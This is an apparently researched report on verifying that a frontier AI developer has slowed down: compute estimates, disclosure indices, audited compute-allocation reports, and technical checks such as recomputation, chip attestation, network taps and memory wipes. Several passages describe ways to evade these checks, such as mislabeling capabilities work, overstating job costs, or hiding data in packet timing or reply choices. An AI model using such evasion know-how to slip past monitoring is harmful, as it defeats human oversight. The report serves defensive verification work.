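Developers can keep their chip utilization secret, but lying about it would not help them much in understating a training total. Suppose an outsider knew that 100,000 H100s had worked on a run for 29 days. Normal utilization would put the total between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A claim of 5 × 10²⁵ would imply that the chips ran at 20% of their peak speed, which other engineers would question. A developer that wanted to understate its total would do better to lie about the time, saying that the run took two weeks and that the chips served customers for the other two.

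For a closed model, only the developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens. Releasing the weights reveals the number of parameters but not the number of tokens. DeepSeek released the weights of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central. Even after such a release, a developer could halve its stated compute total by halving the stated size of its data set, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove the figure.

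### How Epoch AI estimates the missing totals

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute total when one is available. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the parameters and data, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing the utilization. For many leading models, it lacks this information and has to rely on limited, indirect evidence. For example, Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI inferred a total between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP from that.

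When no such details are available, outsiders can estimate compute from test scores. Epoch AI takes models with known compute, fits a curve relating their compute to their scores on each test, and uses those curves to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose totals it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

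Estimating training compute from test scores is a poor way to check a claim of restraint, because it assumes that a model converts FLOP into test scores about as efficiently as its contemporaries do. If a developer found a better algorithm, trained a strong model with less compute and published the true total, the estimate would be too high and the developer would appear to be lying. Epoch AI also declined to use the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. Frontier developers now sell mostly models of that kind.

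Epoch AI gives each of its estimates of training compute one of three labels, each standing for a 90% range. A "confident" estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, almost a thousandfold range. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) gives errors of this size as a reason for companies to publish the numbers themselves.

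In mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI had a compute figure. The New York Times has since put GPT-6 Astra at nearly twice that, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

| Model | Training FLOP | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, from training time, hardware and company statements |
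| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | At most 10²⁶ | Anthropic, quoted by backslashN |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10²⁷ | The New York Times, relayed by Parekh |

The Claude rows show that a rival can't rely much on trends. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to Claude Opus 4 a year later would have used about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used less than a seventh of this. Outsiders can't tell whether the estimate for Opus 4 was too high, Anthropic stopped following the trend, or the models that did follow it are the exceptions that "most" allows for.

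For the newest models, outsiders often have nothing to compare a company's statement with. Ritchie reports that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude estimate of training compute.

### What developers publish now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic survey of company disclosures. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of them about compute. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, published the compute used in the final training run. They were also the only ones to publish a total that included experiments. DeepSeek met four of the nine compute indicators by disclosing the length of its run, the hardware, the provider and how it divided its compute internally, while OpenAI and Anthropic met none.

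Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, which was the only compute indicator that more than half of them met. Developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute generally revealed the least about it. A company earns a point in the index for publishing a figure, whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

Companies can also stop publishing their compute totals. The developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its 2024 model and gave no total the next year. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 to about 41, partly because Wan and colleagues made the test harder by replacing more than half of the indicators and tightening others.

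Documentation for individual models has been patchy too. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5. No model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models, published in December 2026, has a training compute total reported by its developer. Anthropic's statement discloses more than this, but it gives only an upper limit for a group of unnamed models. A rival could not use it to work out how much compute went into any one of them, or whether the next one used less.

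### What a true total leaves out

Even a correct published total covers only the run that produced the released model, and most research compute goes to other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public, while the OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. To get the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu used the hardware formula in reverse, converting FLOP into chip-hours and chip-hours into dollars.

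| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, data generation, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three, because about 40% of its final-run cost comes from a rough guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run.

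The final training run's share of the cost varied widely between IBM and Writer, the two companies that published everything. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its Granite models cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. At Writer, the final run accounted for roughly 80% of the cost. A rival therefore can't estimate the whole research effort by multiplying a published total by a standard factor.

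The cost of one training run looks very small next to the rest of Anthropic's spending on compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting the chips would cost $105 million to $210 million. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that went on serving customers, but a company spending that much could cancel such a run and put the money into experiments without any visible change in its accounts.

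Reinforcement learning makes totals harder to interpret, even when developers include it. The model spends much of this stage producing attempts at a task, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, instead of the 6 used in pretraining. Chips also do this work at lower utilization. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20%, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining on the same type of chip. At 10% utilization, the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would need 117 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that shifted compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning could therefore report a lower total while using the same number of chips for the same length of time.

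A developer can train a small model on synthetic data written by a larger one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one. The larger model may belong to another company. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and the compute behind those answers would not appear in MiniMax's figures. Training totals also leave out inference inside the company. If a developer delays a training run and has thousands of copies of its existing model write code and run experiments in the meantime, none of that work adds to a training total until a new model appears, and most of it may never be counted.

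The same number of FLOP also produces more capability than it used to. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### What a rival learns when the total falls

GPT-5 is the best test case because its training compute total probably did fall. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. New reinforcement learning methods let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI was in a hurry, with Anthropic ahead of it in coding, and applying the new methods to a larger model would have taken longer. Over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on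 course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

If OpenAI had published both totals in August 2025, a rival looking for restraint would have seen it, even if the totals were accurate and an auditor had signed them. This is a worse problem than lying, because penalties for false statements can deter a developer from faking a low total, but a developer that is racing may be able to report one truthfully.

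A lower total can also worry a rival because a strong model trained with little compute suggests that much of its capability came from better methods. Bachler wants the figures published so that the public can tell how much progress comes from compute and how much from methods. Chip factories and power supplies limit the growth of compute, but methods have no such obvious limit. backslashN takes Anthropic's statement as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a cluster small enough to escape monitoring might then be able to train a dangerous model.

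A total would also come too late to check the slowdowns that developers announced in 2026. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run from November to January. Any total for that model will presumably come out when the model does, and it could be the same whichever month the run began.

A rival that trusts a low total learns that the developer didn't put an enormous run into that particular model. This is somewhat useful if the developer has promised to keep its runs below a certain size. A high total is believable because a company claiming restraint has no motive to invent one. A figure for all research compute over a fixed period, including experiments, unreleased models and internal inference, would leave out far less. But an outsider couldn't reconstruct it with either formula, because it would combine many jobs running at different utilizations. Someone would have to check it against the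 developer's own records.

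## Can an auditor confirm how a developer divides its compute?

An auditor who can see a developer's own records could probably confirm a large shift away from capabilities research, but not a small one. The most detailed plan for such an audit comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On November 10, 2026, Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a developer regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a procedure for producing these disclosures. They published it quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

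### From job logs to a public report

The developer first builds a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses. Each job gets an entry with the type of chip, the time the job ran, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also includes the code and data sets, and links to the AI agent that launched the job and to anything the job launched. For inference, the entry also records the model used, the number of tokens, and whether the output later feeds into training. It includes a transcript too, unless the customer's contract forbids the developer from keeping one.

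The developer then converts all its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change each activity's share of the total. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 newer chips for customers. If one newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes a third of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes a quarter, even though the developer is using its chips in the same way. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish their conversion rates, which would let outsiders object to a rate that favors the developer.

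Next, AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. A project that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. The developer also estimates how much compute is idle, because some machines are spare, down or newly arrived.

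Finally, the developer publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them. The report also explains the method, estimates the error rate, lists discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer did not count as capabilities work. In 2026, OpenAI announced its October restart three weeks late. With a fortnightly schedule, a prompt report on the first half of October could have revealed it sooner.

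### What a rival would learn from a change in the shares

In Dean and Larsen's example, the company that isn't holding back uses 66% of its compute for capabilities. That total consists of 64% for research and 2% that serves customers but also produces data the company trains on. Classifiers that detect misuse and other research get 4% each. The company that is holding back uses 20% for capabilities and 11% each for the classifiers and other research.

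If a developer moved from the first set of figures to the second, a rival that saw both and trusted the auditor would learn that the capabilities share had fallen by 70%. The rival could also check part of the report from outside. Raising the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51% should lead to higher usage limits, lower prices or rapidly growing sales. A rival that saw none of these would have reason to doubt the report.

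The rival would also need to know the developer's total compute. If that total grew 3.3-fold while the share used for capabilities research fell from 66% to 20%, the developer would be doing as much of that research as before. Even without growth, 20% can be a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 20% of that is about 240,000. Lifland's best guess is that nearly all pacing proposals need an outsider to verify how many chips a developer has as well as how it uses them.

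The share of compute a developer gives to safety research is a poor guide to whether it has slowed down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. If the extra compute for safety is taken from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The change can still be worthwhile. In a case where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the extra safety work cuts the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also reduced capabilities research. A responsible developer might therefore greatly expand its safety work without slowing down.

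An allocation report would also have helped a rival judge Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. Anthropic's capabilities share would barely change if it gave the freed chips to its researchers for experiments, but would fall if it used them to serve customers.

### Does every slowdown need this check?

Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing down requires checking how the developer divides its compute, unless the developer switches its chips off. A slowdown has to restrict something that goes into AI development, and a developer can get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. A rule that bars a developer from training large models until it has certain safeguards also requires someone to confirm that none of its data centers is training one in the meantime.

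This is a convincing case for accounting for all of a developer's compute, but a weaker one for the rest of the scheme. An auditor can check a waiting period or a limit on the size of training runs without deciding whether any job was safety research. Lifland also says publishing the shares is desirable but not strictly necessary. If they weren't published, a rival would have to rely on the auditor's verdict without seeing any figures.

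There may also be an easier way to verify the shares. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that if the government imposed harsh penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to confirm that a company used a required minimum share of its compute to serve customers. A developer that slows down alone can encourage its staff to speak up, but it can't impose those penalties.

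### Does delaying a training run only store up progress?

Lifland's second argument is about the software overhang, the unused improvements that build up when a developer postpones a run but continues its research. Besides causing a burst of progress later, these improvements could spread to other developers in the meantime, or China could steal them. An auditor who confirmed only that no large run had begun would miss this buildup, so Lifland wants the audit to cover research compute too.

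AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a limit on training compute would lead to a later burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can return to roughly where it would have been. A six-week postponement ends suddenly, since the run can start at full size in January. Progress could probably come close to recovering fully, because six weeks is not much to make up. Some may still be lost for good, because researchers can test many ideas only in small experiments until the run begins, and they have to wait longer for a new model to help them.

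Cutting research compute avoids the problem only to the extent that better software depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve through experiments that use compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable.

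*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. The analysis suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation much. If so, a developer could keep to its cap and still accumulate better methods.

A cap on research compute may limit research more in the future than Barnett's findings suggest. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Dean and Larsen's cap would also cover the inference used to run AI systems as researchers, so as AI does more of the research, the cap would limit the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments they can run.

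Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI's work on its own successors, by a year. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the cap would delay it by more than a month, compared with two or three days for a six-week postponement. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

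elifland and romeo judge compute caps about as good as limits on which models may do AI research, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland and colleagues note that a cap fixed at one percentage gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak. They would prefer to gain that time later, when the risk is higher and more capable models could help with safety research.

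### Capabilities research or safety research?

The hardest judgment in the audit is whether a project counts as capabilities work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly the work that ends up improving capabilities. They look instead for a rule that reasonable experts would apply consistently and that would slow the progress of a developer bound by it.

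A rule that counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet those tests. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety research, and to keep serving outsiders, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, and would not worry much about projects that use little compute. If auditors found the exemptions too hard to apply, the developer could count either or both kinds of exempt work as capabilities work.

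A narrower approach, from the think tank IFP, is to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and encourage companies to move resources away from them only once they pass a threshold. An auditor would have fewer projects to classify but would need to judge each one more finely.

Dean and Larsen think that the exact definition matters little as long as a developer can't do much to advance capabilities with its exempt compute. The random sample of projects is one safeguard against this. Because the chance of picking a project is proportional to its compute, a developer can't easily hide one large project among hundreds of small ones, and gains nothing by splitting it up. Suppose that a tenth of the compute labeled as non-capabilities research really goes to capabilities. The chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one mislabeled project is then

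1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only a fiftieth of the compute is mislabeled, the chance falls to 45%.

These figures assume that readers recognize every mislabeled project. If they recognized only one in five, the chance of catching the developer in the first case would also fall to 45%. Repeating the exercise every two weeks should expose careless labeling quite soon, but readers who were fooled by a description once might well be fooled by it again. Publishing the descriptions helps because a competitor's researchers may spot what an auditor misses.

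In the example of a company that is holding back, non-capabilities research uses only 11% of the compute. A developer disguising much more capabilities work than that would have to report some of it under another heading, most likely customer traffic. An auditor can check reported customer traffic against customers' bills and payments. The audit could also prioritize the biggest jobs, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes for government inspectors.

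Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid most of the classification. A developer would set aside some compute for "transparent" safety research and publish the code and results, apart from approved exceptions. It could still use this compute to improve capabilities, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with every competitor. But researchers might keep the company's best models and code out of their safety experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the work less relevant. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting at about 5% of compute, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it.

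### How large could the error be?

Dean and Larsen say that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its compute shares just to be open has little reason to distort them. But once it has promised to keep its capabilities work under a cap, it makes room for another project whenever it moves one out of the capabilities total. Its records might misdescribe or omit work, and it might move work to another company's computers. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified projects and the use of outside compute, because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie.

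They argue that an audit with additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure depends on the developer accepting a more demanding audit than the basic one. Technical checks on the machines and staff-level access for the auditor are two ways to rely less on the company's own database. The 6% is also an estimate of how well a proposed design would work, and nobody has measured the error of a real audit of this kind.

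If the figure means six percentage points of total compute, a developer that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using as much as 26%. A rival could still easily tell it from a developer using 66%. But the six extra points would give it 30% more compute for capabilities research than it reported, and a rival couldn't be sure that it was keeping to a cap of 15% rather than 20%. A dishonest developer would also use the full margin every time, so its errors wouldn't average out over many reports as honest mistakes tend to.

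### Auditors and penalties

Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Monitoring model safety is a different job from reconciling compute records, though the same auditors might learn to do both. Amodei's proposed legislation would also require auditing.

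Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should be less of a problem for compute audits, because counting chip-hours is much the same whichever model the chips are running. An accounting firm could do the counting. But judging a project's purpose requires someone who understands current AI research, and many such people have worked for the developers or hope to.

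Payment is another threat to an auditor's independence. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens and ran on credits that OpenAI had paid for. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so this needn't disqualify anyone, but a suspicious rival would want to know about it. Stan also reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification would give rivals some assurance about an auditor's standards, but it could come too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

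Dean and Larsen would make false reports risky for a developer by starting with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. California is a natural place to begin, since Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

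Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board liable for the figures would want to be very sure of them and would check their own staff. These checks matter because some employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Dean and Larsen also want each report to deny specifically that the company is misclassifying projects or moving research to outside compute. A court can test a specific denial more easily than a percentage that depends on dozens of judgment calls.

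Financial disclosures also give rivals only limited assurance. American securities law lets investors sue over false statements that matter to investors, but a company could argue that the line between safety and capabilities research doesn't matter to them. Competitors and foreign governments generally couldn't sue on their own behalf. The Chinese government, for example, would trust the disclosures only as much as it trusts American courts.

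### What developers have disclosed so far

No developer appears to have adopted the full scheme. Anthropic has come closest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that the public could follow, and gave some of the company's own figures. Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, and research led by AI took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't holding back gives almost the same share of its research compute, four points out of 68, to non-capabilities work.

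The company made these estimates itself, for a single week, and they don't show how much of its total compute went to research. Anthropic said it planned to have embedded evaluators monitor such measures.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, carries the kind of liability that Dean and Larsen want. It also breaks down the cost of compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, mostly on research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. A rival can trust this breakdown more than a blog post, but it is in dollars rather than chip-hours and doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research.

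Both sets of figures describe Anthropic before its November slowdown, so rivals can use them as a baseline. Anthropic wrote in September that it expected its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. If it published the same measurements for a week in December, along with the customer share and an evaluator's signature, rivals could see whether the numbers had shifted when Anthropic slowed down alone.

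## Can technical checks confirm what a cluster is doing without exposing its secrets?

Technical checks can so far only partly confirm what a cluster is doing without exposing its secrets. A developer's job records reveal a great deal about its research, so no developer would let a rival's engineers read them. Technical checks are meant to confirm one narrow claim, such as that a cluster has run no large training job, while keeping the weights, data and code hidden. Researchers have designs or small prototypes for most of these checks, but none that would yet convince a hostile government.

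*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that builds such prototypes, gives examples of claims worth proving. One is that a set of chips only runs inference. Another is that the model a company uses for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. This second claim is close to what Anthropic's 14-day wait requires.

Baker and colleagues sort the technical checks into features built into AI chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. Any one of these could in principle be enough on its own, and using them together would provide a backup if one failed. But the researchers expect that cheaters will be able to get around all of them until research has advanced considerably.

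### Committing to records and recomputing a sample

The developer divides the record of a cluster's work into segments, each listing the model, inputs, settings and outputs for one part of the work. It computes a hash of each segment and sends it to the checker as the work happens, so it can't alter a record later without being found out. The checker then picks some segments at random, and the developer gives the full records of those segments to a secured computer. The computer repeats the work, compares the results with the records, and reports to the checker only whether they match.

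Suppose that 2% of the logged segments are false and the checker has 200 of them recomputed. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The chance that a sample of a given size includes a false segment barely depends on how many segments the cluster logged. If it logged a million segments of equal size, repeating 200 would take 0.02% of its compute. Small lies are harder to catch. If only 0.2% of the segments are false, a sample of 200 has a 33% chance of including one, and the checker would need about 1,500 segments to reach 95%.

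Whether a 2% lie is small depends on the size of the cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 2% is 2,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a quarter of the ceiling that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) relies on deterrence to make sampling sufficient. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain, and a cheater must avoid detection every time. That reasoning assumes a treaty between states. A developer acting alone has signed no treaty, so getting caught would mainly damage its reputation, and a rival that thought this too weak a deterrent would want a larger sample.

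Recomputation can also fail for innocent reasons. Chips may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes change a word of the output. If one honest segment in a thousand fails to match, a sample of 200 will produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time. The developer would soon lose patience with a checker that investigated every alarm as fraud, but ignoring the alarms would let a cheat pass off false segments as faults by keeping them rare. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual rate of false alarms before the system goes live and agreeing in advance how to investigate them.

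Engineers have made progress on the numerical mismatches. The Verde system gets identical outputs from several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit arithmetic. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with a method called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. DiFR tolerates small numerical differences and compares the tokens a model produced with those a reference copy would have chosen given the same random seed.

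Recomputation only tests work that the developer logged, so it can't detect a training run missing from the records, however large the sample. To detect such a run on a known cluster, the checker needs evidence that the developer doesn't write, such as copies of network traffic or meter readings. This evidence would still miss a run on a hidden cluster.

### Proofs about training

A training transcript is a record of a training run that contains the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The checker's computer starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares its result with the recorded checkpoint. A match is good evidence that this part of the run went as described.

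A transcript therefore supports a positive claim, such as that a run used a stated number of FLOP. The developer needs more evidence to show that no other large run took place. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of everything its chips did, lets the checker test the register, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

Checking training is harder than checking inference. Each step depends on the one before, so the developer has to store checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up at least two terabytes. All the software involved also has to behave repeatably, and an update to any part of it can break this. A dishonest developer could also write code or choose data specifically to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the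 unsolved problems.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing what went into it, so no trusted computer would need to repeat the calculation. Existing systems are slow, and can take hundreds of seconds to prove one query to a model with a billion parameters. They have not handled full training runs or gone much beyond 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Faster methods commit to the whole calculation and then open only a few random points in it, which gives up some certainty. Cankaya would start with recomputation and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

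### Signed reports from chips

Some AI chips can also provide evidence of what software they are running. They have a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. Each chip contains a private key that should never leave it. The chip hashes the software it is loading and signs the hash with the key, and an outsider can verify the signature. A matching hash would give a rival evidence that the chip was running an inference program the rival had already approved.

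The signature takes almost no compute. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But the rival has to trust the chip's maker, which for most of the hardware at American developers is another American company. It must also believe that nobody has extracted the signing key, since anyone who has it can sign a false report. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

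Cankaya wants the field to stop looking for a complex chip that two hostile states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can hide a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This change adds no parts and is almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and never got past extremely simple chips.

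A possible compromise is to leave the AI chip unchanged and put a secure processor beside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such a device, which would sit in a secure enclosure and could keep logs and count FLOP across many chips working together. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues were more cautious because the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

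### Limiting the network, or tapping it

Inference and training put very different loads on a network. Chips that serve customers mostly receive and send text, while chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the adjustments each chip has calculated for the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit that would permit inference but block training. A data center would connect perhaps 128 chips to one another at full speed but give them only a low-bandwidth connection to everything else.

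Suppose a group of 128 H100s serves 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second, and the limit on its outside connection is a hundred times that to allow for overheads. A model with a trillion parameters has about two terabytes of gradients, which would take 14 hours to pass through the connection once. A large training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. On its own, the group could perform only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

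The limit uses no compute and requires no access to code. Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor modifications to existing technology, though the rival would have to see the cabling and be sure that nobody changed it afterwards. The main threat to the limit is research on distributed training, which seeks ways for distant machines to exchange less data. If a developer compressed its gradients a thousandfold, each exchange in the example would take 50 seconds.

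A network tap copies traffic without slowing it. In Cankaya's design for inference, taps sit on every link out of a group of a few hundred chips. They hash the traffic without interpreting it and send the checker only the hashes. The developer keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job. When the checker challenges some hashes, the developer must supply the matching traffic. A secured computer then runs the declared model on the inputs in that traffic and checks whether it produces the same outputs.

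This catches some work that the developer didn't log, because the tap records everything that leaves the group. The developer could still train a model inside the group, but it would have to hide the result in ordinary-looking traffic, for example by varying the timing of packets or encoding data in its choice between equally plausible replies. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity for hidden data. If that means 0.01% of the text traffic in the example above, the group could leak 40 bytes a second, and two terabytes of weights would take about 1,600 years. The same limit would stop a developer from secretly generating attempts at reinforcement learning tasks on its inference chips and sending them to a training cluster.

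The developer fears that a tap built by its rival will leak secrets, and the rival fears that the developer's own tap will hash false traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes that processors trusted by different sides check the same hashes. Cankaya adds that the two sides need to agree only on parts simple enough to inspect, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibers, which sends a copy of the light signal to each side. The developer's equipment then receives and resends the tap's messages to remove any signal hidden in the timing or color of the light, and a second splitter lets the rival's device check that nothing else has changed.

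The cost of taps at the boundary of a data center depends on how much traffic crosses it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note also by Cankaya, bases its cost estimate on total traffic of at most a hundred times what customers' requests would generate, but the actual makeup of that traffic is not yet known. Monitoring training would require a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on the very fast links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the light on those links without losing the signal. The device that removes hidden signals is also unfinished. The most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and a treaty would probably require a purpose-built device.

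### Power meters and memory wipes

A power meter is far simpler than a tap and can show that a cluster is off or nearly idle. It is hard to tell training from inference by power use when the developer is trying to disguise one as the other. Scher and Thiergart think this might be possible if the checker had temporary access to the code and could record what each kind of job looks like.

The meter may be more useful for bookkeeping. Its readings help establish the total computing a cluster could have done, and the checker can subtract the jobs it has confirmed by recomputation. But the developer can overstate the computing its declared jobs needed. If it reports 1,000 chip-hours for a job that good software would finish in 700, it has 300 left to use in secret. Utilization also varies between honest runs, so a checker who could not tell how much a job should need would have to tolerate large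 overstatements. Baker and colleagues list this as another open problem.

Memory wipes rely on the fact that a training run has to store its half-finished model somewhere. The checker sends a random seed, and the machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from it. The checker then requests the numbers stored at random locations. A machine that had kept a secret checkpoint wouldn't have room for all the numbers and would have to recalculate any missing ones the checker requested.

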